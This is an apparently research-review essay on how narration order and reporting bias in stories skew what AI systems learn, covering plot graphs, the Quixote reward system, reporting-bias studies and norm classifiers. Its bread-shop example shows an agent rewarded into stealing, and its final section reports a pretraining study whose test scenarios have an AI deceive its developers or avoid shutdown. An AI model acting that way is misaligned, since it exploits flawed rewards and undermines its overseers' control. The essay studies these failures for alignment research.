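Yao and Huang checked how much of everyday life the pairs covered by comparing them with scripts for activities such as baking a cake. Regneri, Koller and Pinkal had collected these scripts in *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* by asking volunteers over the internet to write them. The pairs included 48 percent of the neighbouring steps in the scripts.

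The filter kept an average of 17 paragraphs per book, and a novel usually has well over a thousand. It discarded most dialogue, including many of the passages in which characters make promises, accuse each other and explain why they did something. Taking one main event from each sentence also lost most of what a narrator puts in a clause with "because" or "before".

The filter probably removes many flashbacks too. The program ignores participles when it chooses main events, so from the backward telling of Tom and Mara it would probably keep "took" and drop every participle that follows "had". A flashback that begins "Three months earlier" and continues in the simple past could pass every rule. But a flashback that filled whole paragraphs would do little harm, because the program never compares events in different paragraphs.

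As a result, the program learns only routines that fit into a paragraph. It can learn that people park before they get out of the car, but not that an unpaid debt leads to a quarrel fifty pages later. Yao and Huang's results are good evidence that narration order is a fair guide to event order within plain passages of fiction, but they don't show that this holds for whole novels.

### Plot graphs

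A plot graph records a situation's possible events and the constraints on their order. In Purdy and Riedl's *Reading Between the Lines*, a constraint from *A* to *B* means that *B* may not occur until *A* has. Other links mark events that can't both occur in one story.

Li and colleagues learned plot graphs from stories they commissioned through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker wrote a short account of an assigned situation, such as a bank robbery or a date at the cinema. In *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, Li (2015) reports paying between 60 cents and a dollar per story and needing 60 to 80 stories for each graph.

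These stories are much easier to learn from than novels. The instructions were to use simple language, put one activity in each sentence, use names instead of pronouns, and describe everything from beginning to end. Li and colleagues required strict chronological order. Li names flashbacks and foreshadowing as obstacles to learning from ordinary text collections, and commissioned new stories partly to avoid them.

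The program first groups sentences that describe the same event, such as "Sally handed John the bag" and "Sally gave the bag to John". It compares their grammar, the meanings of their words and how far through the story each one comes. Using position helps it separate waiting in line for tickets from waiting in line for popcorn, but also gives narration order some influence even at this stage. If a story ended with a flashback to buying the tickets, the program would rate that sentence as slightly less similar to other sentences about buying tickets.

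Next, for each pair of events, the program counts how many stories tell *A* before *B*. It turns the count into a confidence score:

confidence(*A* before *B*) = Σ<sub>*i* = 1 to *k* − 1</sub> C(*n*, *i*) / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

In the simplest case, *n* is the number of stories that mention both events, and *k* is the number of those that mention *A* first. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The score is roughly the chance that *n* tosses of a fair coin would give fewer than *k* heads. The program keeps the constraint if the score is above a threshold.

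A second step restores some constraints that the threshold excluded. If *B* comes about three sentences after *A* in the average story but the graph doesn't order them, the program looks for a constraint that would put them the right distance apart. It adds the constraint if this makes the whole graph fit the stories better and doesn't create a loop. These distances also come from narration order, and are negative when *B* comes first in a story, so the second step can't correct for flashbacks.

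Li tested the graph for the cinema date by asking 144 workers which of two events was more likely to come first. The workers agreed with 70 percent of the sampled constraints between neighbouring events, and with all of those on which they were unanimous. They agreed with only 28 percent of the cases where the graph left two events unordered, so the program seems to have missed constraints more often than it added false ones. The test used sentences that Li had grouped by hand, so errors in grouping didn't affect it.

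*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) reports that new stories generated from such graphs were about as good as simple stories by untrained writers. The order of events seems to have been an exception. When Li asked people to edit bank robbery stories until they made sense, they moved 21 percent of the events in the generated stories, compared with 4 percent in human-written ones and 64 percent in random sequences. Some of the moves may have reflected taste, since the graph allowed more than one order. Still, event order was hard to learn even from stories without flashbacks.

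### How many flashbacks it takes to reverse a constraint

For the bank robbery graph, Li set the confidence threshold at 0.75. Suppose *A* always happens before *B* (for example, the teller hands over the money before the robber drives away), but some writers open with the getaway. If 40 stories tell both events and 23 of them tell *A* first, the confidence is 0.79 and the program learns the constraint. With 22, the confidence is 0.68 and the program doesn't learn it. The table shows the results before the second step for collections of different sizes. Each entry is the number of stories that tell *B* first.

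| Stories that tell both events | Correct constraint | No constraint | Backward constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–7 | 8–12 | 13–20 |
| 40 | 0–17 | 18–22 | 23–40 |
| 100 | 0–46 | 47–53 | 54–100 |
| 1,000 | 0–488 | 489–511 | 512–1,000 |

A simpler rule would apply the threshold directly to the share of stories. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) seems to describe such a rule, with a threshold of 0.6 on "statistical frequency". With a threshold of 0.75, the rule would lose the correct constraint once a quarter of the stories told *B* first, and would learn it backwards only when more than three-quarters did. It learns fewer backward constraints than the confidence score does, but loses many more correct ones.

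The choice of rule would matter a great deal for ordinary fiction. If flashbacks affected every pair of events at random, at the 23.9 percent rate of the test stories by Sakhawat and colleagues, and the program had 40 stories for each pair, the simpler rule would lose about half of the correct constraints, while the confidence score would lose about 0.3 percent. The simpler rule would lose so many because the share of stories in event order would be barely above 75 percent.

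But flashbacks aren't random, and for pairs of events that writers often reverse, such as a murder and the discovery of the body, a larger library makes the program more likely to learn the wrong order. Suppose 55 percent of crime stories tell the discovery before the killing. The program would learn no constraint from 20 stories, but from 1,000 it would learn that the discovery has to come first. More data removes random errors about order but reinforces errors that come from the order most writers use.

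A backward constraint could also misrepresent what causes what. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl generally assume that order constraints are causal, so that *B* can't happen without *A*. A program that learned from backward tellings that Mara takes the bicycle before Tom borrows the money would treat the theft as a condition for the loan, and could never generate the story in the right order. Such an error could also affect the rewards in Quixote, a later system that turns plot graphs into rewards for an artificial agent.

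Language models have an advantage over all these counting programs, because they can use tense and connectives to recognise a reversal. Suppose every story in a library tells *B* before *A*, although *A* always happens first. A reader who misses a share *m* of the reversals will get the order wrong in that share of the stories. If the reader then adopts the order found in most stories, they will learn the routine backwards only when *m* is above one half.

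For DeepSeek, *m* was around 0.17. At that rate, most of the evidence would support the correct order even in a library of only detective novels. But a language model doesn't literally take a majority vote, and *m* could be much higher during pretraining, especially for long flashbacks with few cues.

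## What do models learn from the events that stories leave out?

A model that puts every event of a story in the right order can still learn a false picture of life, because narrators skip what everyone expects and report what is unusual. Language models learn many things that writers rarely state. But when they predict the next word, they don't fill in a missing step the way human readers do, and older models exaggerated rare and dramatic events. None of the experiments isolates the effect of fiction, and few tested recent models.

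### Why narrators skip the ordinary

Paying comes near the end of the restaurant script, but few storytellers mention it. The standard explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Anyone who has eaten in a restaurant can infer the payment. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme added in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that people also prefer to talk about what interests them. They used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often texts mention them.

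In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. People write "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Counts of single words are crude, since a writer can describe a hug without using the word, but mentions of crashes can be compared with the number of actual crashes. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. Some of the mentions must refer to other years, other countries or films, but they can hardly explain such a large gap.

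Writers couldn't fix this by mentioning ordinary events more often, because readers would look for a reason for each mention. If someone reports that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", listeners may infer that she usually doesn't. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) uses this example to introduce atypicality inferences, in which people who are told something obvious infer that it isn't typical in this case. A novelist who recorded every payment would likewise suggest that the characters don't usually pay.

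### The diner who leaves without paying

The following numbers are invented to show how large the distortion can get. Suppose 99 percent of diners pay, and 5 percent of stories about those diners mention the payment. The other 1 percent leave without paying, and 80 percent of stories about them mention that.

| What the diner does | Share of diners | How often stories mention it | Share of all stories | Share of mentioned outcomes |
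|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 99% | 5% | 4.95% | 86% |
| Leaves without paying | 1% | 80% | 0.80% | 14% |

Non-payment makes up about 14 percent of the outcomes on the page, against 1 percent in the world. In general, if a share *q* of people do something unusual, and stories mention the unusual act at a rate *a* and the usual one at a rate *b*, the unusual act's share of the mentions is

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

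Only the ratio of the two rates matters, and here it is 16. The odds of non-payment are 1 to 99 in the world and 16 to 99 on the page. With the same ratio, something one person in ten does would make up 64 percent of mentions and look like normal behaviour. A bigger library doesn't help with this, just as it doesn't help with the order of events in crime stories.

A reader's error depends on what the reader assumes about events the stories leave out. More than 94 percent of these stories don't mention the bill. A reader who assumes that the diner paid in all of those will estimate non-payment at 0.8 percent, slightly below the true figure. A reader who counts only the stories that mention the bill will greatly overestimate non-payment.

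Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning both figures. After "He finished his coffee and", the writer will probably move on to something else, so the model should give little probability to any mention of the bill. But when the writer is clearly about to reveal whether the diner paid, the correct probability for non-payment is 14 percent, and training pushes the model towards it. The model may not give the same figure when someone asks how many diners leave without paying, since its training data may include a trade magazine that reports the real rate.

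Even a model that believed the 14 percent would not necessarily approve more of leaving without paying. Its descriptive norm would be wrong, but its injunctive norm could still be right, since the narrator might call the man a thief in every one of those stories. Mentions of people leaving without paying may even teach this norm better than mentions of payment would, because "left without paying" is worth saying only where people are supposed to pay. Gordon and Van Durme recommend this kind of sentence as a source of common knowledge. For example, a careful reader can infer from "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses usually break.

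A wrong descriptive norm can still do harm. A model that has an ordinary view of theft but overestimates how common it is might advise a restaurant owner to take a deposit from every customer, or treat an honest person who forgot their wallet as a likely cheat.

### Do models inherit the bias?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the earlier comparison using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the leading models of the time. They used published statistics to estimate how often actions and events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in an American's lifetime. They compared these frequencies with word counts from the web and with the models' scores for completions of sentences such as "The person is ___."

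The models assigned some probability to actions that writers seldom mention, and their estimates for blinking and eating were closer to real life than the word counts were. But their estimates for breathing and thinking were worse, and they overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen even more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi summarised the errors with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. By this measure, all three models were further from real life than the word counts, which scored 2.94. RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77.

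BERT's top-scoring completion of "The person is" was "killed", at 7.5 percent. This may be a decent guess about what someone would write next. A writer who calls somebody "the person" could well be reporting a crime or an accident, and nobody writes "The person is breathing" without a reason. The test therefore partly measures how well the models learned what people write. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that such scores aren't real frequencies, though researchers often use them to judge what is plausible.

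The training text also mattered. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying in particular. RoBERTa learned from the web and overestimated newsworthy events such as being arrested. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on novels would probably overestimate whatever novelists like to write about, but this experiment didn't include one.

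Larger models reduced at least one form of the bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours models associated with objects matched the text more closely than they matched human perception. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias, namely those that come from which words appear near each other. A model can learn a banana's one usual colour from many kinds of text, but it is harder to learn from reading how often people pay their debts or keep their promises.

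More recent models still often disagree with people about which everyday events are typical. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, collected 2,354 situations, each paired with a typical and a less typical event. For instance, when Anahita thanks her boss, the typical event is that she means it, and the less typical one is that she is in tears. They had 330 people rate how likely each event was in general, and compared the majority's answers with those of ten models, which they questioned in several ways. Of the 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning had an agreement (kappa) above 0.4 for both kinds of event, with 0.43 for the typical events and 0.51 for the less typical ones.

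These scores are modest, but many of the items were hard to judge. Another model had written most of the events, and people called the "typical" event likely and the other unlikely in only 36 percent of the newly written situations. Agreement scores also don't show the direction of the errors. If models learn from reporting bias, they should overrate the unusual event, but a kappa of 0.43 could equally result from underrating it.

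People who caption photographs also leave out events, rarely mentioning what happens before or after the moment shown. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions that developers use to train models on images. They estimate that only 0.2 percent of the captions in one huge collection contain real information about what happens before or after. Models trained on that collection scored between 51.5 and 59 percent when choosing between a "before" and an "after" caption, where guessing gives 50 percent. Neither more data nor larger models improved these scores.

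When instructions explicitly asked for information about time, 44 of 100 new captions contained useful information about it, compared with 2 of 100 under ordinary instructions. Asking only for longer captions didn't have this effect. Some closed models, whose makers don't disclose their training data, did far better on the test, and OpenAI's o1 got 97 percent. If stories work like captions, adding another million novels to the training data would leave the same gaps, but a smaller amount of text that spells out ordinary events might fill them.

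### Filling in the missing step

Reporting bias would matter less if models inferred unstated events as they read. *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision* (Zhou, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) presents TRACIE, a test of whether models can place such events in time. Annotators read very short stories and wrote down events that the stories imply but never mention. In one story, Tom is afraid of getting braces, wears them for a while and has them removed. The unstated event is that Tom avoids foods he can't eat with braces. A model has to decide whether this "starts before the braces are removed".

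The researchers got 98 percent right on a sample of 100 questions after discussing their disagreements. T5-Large, an ordinary language model of the time, got 67.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It had been trained on a small set of examples that the researchers had balanced so that guessing from the wording wouldn't help.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that common sense is enough to answer 65 percent of the questions without the story. A person who answered those correctly and guessed on the rest would score 82.5 percent (65 + 35/2). T5-Large got 52.6 percent without the story, which suggests that it knew very little about the usual order of such events.

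The model's accuracy on questions about when events start rose from 68.1 to 80.6 percent when the researchers gave it two kinds of event pairs from Wikipedia. In the first kind, a writer had linked the events with "before" or "after" in one sentence. In the second, the events had dates or clock times and could be far apart in the text. The researchers wanted the second kind because writers save effort by leaving out trivial inferences, so some related events rarely appear close together. The second kind alone raised accuracy to 79.9 percent, while the first kind alone lowered it to 63.7 percent. The text did contain information about ordinary sequences, but it was spread across distant passages, where a model would find it less easily.

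Zhou and colleagues' best system, which also estimated how long events last, scored 78.9 percent on the whole test. It still tended to predict that events ended later than they did. The researchers suspected that it overestimated durations because of biases in what people write.

Early general-purpose chat models did no better. *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports TRACIE scores between 58 and 66.4 percent for GPT-4, depending on the prompt. It gives the human score as 82.5 percent, but this matches the estimate for people who haven't seen the story, so the real gap was probably much wider. The leading models of 2026 may well have closed that gap, since they are far better at reasoning about short texts, but there don't seem to be any published TRACIE scores for them.

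The questions in TRACIE direct models to the missing event. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without such a question. The researchers wrote 21 stories about everyday activities, each with an early step that makes a later one possible. In the first version of one story, a woman baking a cake gets the decorations and, about 70 words later, adds star-shaped sprinkles. In the second version she has no decorations, and the third doesn't mention them.

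The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories in short chunks. For the models, they calculated the surprisal of each word in the later step:

surprisal(*w*) = −log P(*w* | the story so far).

A word has a high surprisal if the model gave it a low probability. Earlier research found that people generally take longer to read such words. Only the seven models in the last column reliably detected the contradiction in the second version, both in these stories and in a larger set.

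| Versions compared | People reading the later step | Seven GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier step denied or stated | Slower when denied | More surprised when denied |
| Earlier step left out or stated | No significant difference | More surprised when left out |
| Earlier step left out or denied | Faster when left out | None significantly less surprised when left out, and one more surprised |

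People read about the sprinkles as easily when the story had skipped the decorations as when it had mentioned them, apparently because they assumed that a person who decorates a cake has something to decorate it with. The models treated the skipped step much like a denied one. GPT-3, for example, gave the word "added" a probability of 0.09 when the story had mentioned the decorations, 0.02 when it had left them out and 0.01 when it had denied them.

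Hong and colleagues suggest that the words "cake decorations" made sprinkles more probable even in the sentence about not having any. If so, the models relied partly on which words go together rather than on what could happen. Similarly, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models had particular trouble preferring a possible event to an impossible one when the possible event was unusual and the impossible one involved a word related to the context.

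The models may have learned the script despite these results. A writer who hasn't mentioned decorations may be less likely to mention sprinkles later, in which case a model that predicts well would give sprinkles a higher surprisal. Reading times instead measure how easily people fit a sentence into the story once it is there. With only 21 stories, the study could also have missed small differences. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't let them see its probabilities.

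Vera Demberg, one of the researchers, has since helped test newer models on a related question. People don't always find the most predictable word the easiest to read. If a story introduces Mary as a surprising person, they find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, because they expect something worth telling. Liu, Oh and Demberg looked for this effect in nine Llama and Qwen models in *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026). Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained the more probable word.

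That is partly a limit of prediction, because there are countless odd things to dig a hole with, and any single one is likely to be less probable than a shovel. When the researchers let models complete the sentences freely, the completions did become more varied and less typical. When asked, reasoning models also judged the odd event more fitting, but only if the text gave an explicit cue such as the word "surprising". With subtler cues, the results were inconsistent.

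Readers need this kind of judgment to correct for reporting bias. To avoid treating the diner who runs off as typical, they have to realise that the narrator mentioned him because he was unusual. The findings suggest that a reasoning model can make this correction when someone asks it about a text and the text is explicit. During pretraining nobody asks, and narrators seldom say that the events are exceptional, so the only hint is usually that someone thought them worth telling.

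### When the story ends before the costs appear

A story also leaves out whatever happens after it ends. The story of Tom and Mara stops when she takes his bicycle, so the reader never finds out whether Tom misses a job interview because he can't get there or whether Mara loses a friend over it.

Stories leave out some consequences because they are certain. Gordon and Van Durme note that nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", whereas someone who crashes a car may well add that it was a write-off, since the damage could have been slight. Others come too late or happen to people the narrator isn't following. If the restaurant takes the unpaid bill out of the waiter's wages at the end of the month, a story about the diner is unlikely to mention the deduction.

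Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of thieves eventually get caught, but half of the arrests happen after the story ends. A reader who assumes that a thief still free on the last page got away with it will conclude that only 30 percent get caught. Statisticians call such data censored. When a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial, researchers conclude only that the patient survived at least that long, but a reader of fiction can easily mistake a character's situation at the end of the story for the final outcome.

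Fiction can also err in the other direction, by exaggerating how often wrongdoers are punished. Authors often punish villains because readers like to see it, and sometimes they have had to. From 1934, Hollywood's studios enforced a code that forbade films from making audiences sympathize with crime, so a library of scripts from that period would probably contain this exaggeration. The balance therefore has to be counted separately for each kind of fiction, and even then the count would not show what a model learns from the stories.

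The most relevant figures from Gordon and Van Durme are about success in web text, not justice in fiction. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. A reader who relied on these counts would overestimate the chance of winning a race.

Shwartz and Choi's examples suggest that models can predict dramatic consequences instead of ordinary ones. They gave several models the sentence "The man received a parking ticket" and asked for the result. In one of its three attempts, the original GPT wrote that he had to pay for the ticket. Two versions of GPT-2 each wrote at least once that he was arrested. These are a few samples from small, old models, but they show how a model could overestimate the punishment for a minor offence even if stories often leave punishments out.

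Leaving out consequences may affect a model's values more than leaving out the moment when diners pay the bill. A model's estimate of how many diners leave without paying can be wrong without changing its judgment that they shouldn't. But part of the reason they shouldn't is that somebody else has to bear the cost. A model trained on a hundred funny stories about diners climbing out of the toilet window, and none in which the bill comes out of the waiter's wages, could describe the diners' behavior accurately and still treat it as a harmless prank.

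## How are values learned from stories, and where would errors of order enter?

Stories can change how an AI system behaves, but the harm a mistake about event order would do depends on how the system learns. It could do the most harm in Quixote, a 2016 system that rewards an agent for carrying out a story's events in sequence. A single constraint that put two events in the wrong order could make stealing more rewarding than paying. A mistake about order would do almost no harm in a program that learns from single acts that someone has labelled right or wrong. Language models learn from whole documents, and the closest experiments on them changed the documents' content about AI, but apparently not the order in which events were told.

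### Stories as a source of values

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) argue that programmers can't list everything an artificial agent must not do, so the agent should learn values instead, and that it could learn them from stories. They hypothesize that an AI able to read and understand stories can learn the values that people in a culture follow without stating them.

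Stories are plentiful and easy to obtain, and they show people queuing, apologising and keeping promises in all kinds of situations. But narrators tend to skip what everyone takes for granted, so the most tacit values are the easiest to leave out. The hypothesis also depends on the AI understanding the stories. A reader who wrongly thinks Mara took the bicycle before Tom borrowed her money learns something from the story, but not how people in that culture view debts.

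### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote in detail. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a virtual world, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. Normally a programmer has to design the rewards, but Quixote calculates them from stories in four steps.

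1. **Cleaning.** Quixote learns a plot graph from many people's stories about the same task, using the method of Li and colleagues, and discards sentences that fit none of its events. It then produces the sequences that the graph allows. Harrison and Riedl call each of these sequences a plot.
2. **Matching.** The people who wrote the stories knew nothing about the virtual world, so Quixote has to find out which of its actions correspond to which events. It removes any event that matches no action.
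3. **Building a trajectory tree.** Quixote merges the plots into a tree. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one plot, and the agent's place in the tree shows how far through the story it is. Without the tree, an agent with a reward for entering a building could go in and out of it forever.
4. **Setting rewards.** An action that moves the agent forward in the tree earns up to 2 points. Any other action costs 1 point.

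For the matching step, Quixote turns every sentence and every action label into a list of numbers, and compares them with the formula

sim(*E*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*e* ∈ *E*</sub> cos(*e*, *A*).

Here *E* is the group of *n* sentences that describe an event, *A* is the action, and cos measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1. The reward for an action that advances the plot is 2 × sim(*E*, *A*), so a doubtful match gets a smaller reward than a good one.

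Harrison and Riedl relied on the cleaning step to deal with events that writers had skipped or put in the wrong order. If one writer mentions the arrest before the robbery, the graph keeps the order the others used. If one forgets to say that the teller handed over the money, the event stays in the graph because other writers mentioned it. But cleaning can't correct a wrong order that most writers use, or restore an event that nearly all of them leave out.

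### How a backward constraint rewards theft

An agent in a virtual world has to learn to buy bread, and the task ends as soon as it leaves the shop. The honest sequence is to take the bread, pay and leave. The table shows the agent's total reward for this sequence and for taking the bread and leaving without paying, if every match is perfect.

| What Quixote has learned from the stories | Take, pay, leave | Take, leave |
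|---|---|---|
| Customers pay before they leave | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Customers pay and leave, in either order | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Customers leave before they pay | 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Customers take the bread and leave (no story mentions paying) | 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

In the third row, most of the writers opened with the customer leaving the shop and mentioned the payment afterwards. If the agent pays before leaving, it loses a point because the next event in the tree is leaving. The task is over by the time payment would earn a reward, so the agent learns to steal, even though the customer paid in every story.

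Losing the constraint, as in the second row, does no harm here, because the agent can still earn more by paying first. Quixote's method for learning plot graphs can either lose the constraint or reverse it, depending on how many writers reverse the events, so the difference matters. The last row, where the payment is missing from the stories, has the same totals as the third, where it appears in the wrong place, so the two errors are equally bad for this agent.

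These rewards are only an illustration, and nobody has reported a Quixote agent that learned to steal in this way. In their experiments, Harrison and Riedl reduced the weight of later rewards by 10 percent per step. That would change the totals in the table but not which sequence has the highest total.

A backward constraint would be easier to notice if one event physically depended on the other. If the tree put a robber's escape with the money before the teller handing it over, the agent could never get past that point, and its designers would soon find out. But a customer can physically leave the shop without paying, so the wrong order there produces an agent that seems to work.

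### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in Robbery World, a simulated bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally and the police. The characters have 97 possible actions between them. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies. For training they used the 60 bank robbery stories that Li and colleagues had commissioned. In one, John shows Sally his gun, gets the money and leaves. Sally then calls the police, and a court convicts John.

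The first tests used two simple rewards and no stories. When the agent was rewarded for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it was rewarded for getting John out with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the money and left without dealing with Sally. Both solutions are efficient but don't resemble a robbery as people imagine it.

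Cleaning the 60 stories gave about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of the same events. The matching step then reduced this number drastically. How far depended on the similarity threshold, the score an action needs before it counts as a match for an event. (This is a separate setting from the confidence threshold for order constraints.)

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Points in the tree | What the agent learned |
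|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | An odd robbery, with many rewards for showing Sally the gun |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with matches chosen by hand |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |

At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote accepted matches that made no sense. For example, the event "John sees Sally" has no real counterpart among the 97 actions, but an unrelated action could still score above the threshold. At 0.8, Quixote found no match for any event involving the police, so it removed them all. Some writers had described the consequences of the crime, and Quixote deleted those descriptions before the agent began to learn.

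At 0.7, the agent learned two useful steps that it had no direct reward for: Sally taking the money out of the register and the police arriving. Quixote had found no match for either, so the agent presumably learned them because later events depended on them. Harrison and Riedl see this ability to fill gaps between the events of a story as an advantage of reinforcement learning.

When stories leave out steps, reinforcement learning can restore those that are physically necessary, but not those that are only morally necessary. The agent fills each gap with whatever leads most easily to the next reward. If the police have to arrive before they can arrest anyone, the agent will learn to make them arrive. But a customer can leave a shop without paying, so an agent whose stories never mention payment has no reason to add it.

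Harrison and Riedl's measure of success would also have hidden errors of order. They called an agent's behaviour consistent if its sequence of events matched one of the plots it had trained on. Every agent trained with Quixote passed, including the odd one at 0.6. An agent that followed a backward constraint would have passed too, because the plots would have contained the same mistake.

Even with the events in the right order, the agent learned to act out a robbery. Harrison and Riedl intended this, since they were developing characters for video games, but it shows that a typical sequence of events is not a moral standard. The people who wrote the stories presumably disapproved of robbing banks, and at least one sent John to prison. The agent still earned points for John's threats, just as it did for Sally's call to the police. Quixote learns a descriptive norm, in this case how people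 think bank robberies usually go. This norm becomes a guide to good conduct only if somebody chooses stories in which the characters behave well.

### Labels for single acts

Another approach is to tell the program which acts are good. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, noted that fiction writers often assume readers know their society's norms, and that stories seldom come with moral labels. They found an exception in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In every strip, Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't.

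The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They labelled everything Gallant did as normative and everything Goofus did as non-normative, and replaced both names with pronouns so that a program couldn't just look for the names. They used half of the sentences for training and half for testing. BERT classified 90.8 percent of the test sentences correctly after this training and 61.4 percent without it. Twenty people agreed with the comic strip on 81.8 percent. The trained model probably did better than people because it had learned the magazine's standards, while they had to rely on their own.

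Narration order can't mislead this classifier, because it labels one sentence at a time and never has to determine what happened first or who provoked whom. If an editor shuffled all the panels of all the strips, every sentence would keep its label and the classifier would learn the same thing.

The method can't take provocation into account. "Mara took his bicycle" would get the same label whether Tom had broken a promise to her or had never met her. The method works for *Goofus & Gallant* because the strip shows conduct that is good or bad more or less regardless of what came before. In a dispute between friends over a loan, blame depends mostly on the order of events, which the method ignores.

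Labels can also confuse what people usually do with what they ought to do. To test their classifier on other stories, Frazier and colleagues collected labels for events from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers. In one entry, a man deep in debt forges a friend's name to save himself from ruin. The researchers asked workers to label each event as normative or not, and told them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which is more a question of what is usual than of what is right. They also discarded events that the workers disagreed about, leaving 555 of 900, so the test probably leaves out the hardest moral cases.

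*Moral Stories*, a dataset that Denis Emelin and colleagues published in 2021, keeps more context. Each short story states a norm, a situation and what someone wants to achieve. It then gives one action that respects the norm and one that violates it, each with its consequence. This format deals with both of the problems that narrators cause, because the parts always come in the same order and the consequence is always included. Unlike a model learning from ordinary fiction, a model that learns from these stories doesn't need to work out the order of events from tense or guess what the narrator left out.

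### Rewards that ignore order

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also avoids errors of order, but without labelling any conduct. Like Quixote, it rewards an agent for behaving like the characters in a story. It needs only one story and discards its sequence.

The program turns the story into a set of facts with three parts, such as ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩. While the agent explores a text-based game, the program keeps a similar set of facts about the game. Whenever a new fact about the game matches one from the story, the agent gets a bonus. Its total reward at each step is

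*r*′ = *r* + α*n*ρ + β*r*<sub>e</sub>,

where *r* is the ordinary game score, *n* is the number of new matches, ρ is the bonus for each, and *r*<sub>e</sub> is a reward for exploring. The numbers α and β set how much the two extra rewards count.

In one game, the player wakes up and has to go to work. The ordinary score gives an agent no reason to do anything but leave the house. When the agent is given a story about someone who eats a Pop-Tart and showers before work, it also earns bonuses for doing those things. Peng and colleagues write that the set of facts "intentionally does not capture the order of events". The agent learns by trial and error which things it has to do first.

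This method would treat the forward and backward tellings of Tom and Mara as the same story, since both contain the same loan and bicycle. It would also get the agent in the bread shop to pay in the case where Quixote failed. If paying and leaving each earn a bonus and leaving ends the task, the agent does best by paying first, whatever order the narrator used. But discarding order doesn't fix omissions, so if the narrator never mentions the payment, the agent gets no bonus for it. An agent learning from a story about a robbery would also still be rewarded for robbery.

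### Texts about AI in pretraining

Developers of language models don't usually turn stories into rewards like these. The closest evidence on whether pretraining text affects a model's values comes from experiments with texts about AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, the researchers removed most texts about AI. For two others, they added millions of short documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

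The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI's developers or users would not want it. Examples include deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers' added documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| What the model had read about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
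|---|---|---|
| The usual mix of texts | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual mix, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual mix, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about how AIs behave can therefore change how it acts when told that it is an AI. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to the textbook scenarios. Much of that effect remained after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the usual mix.

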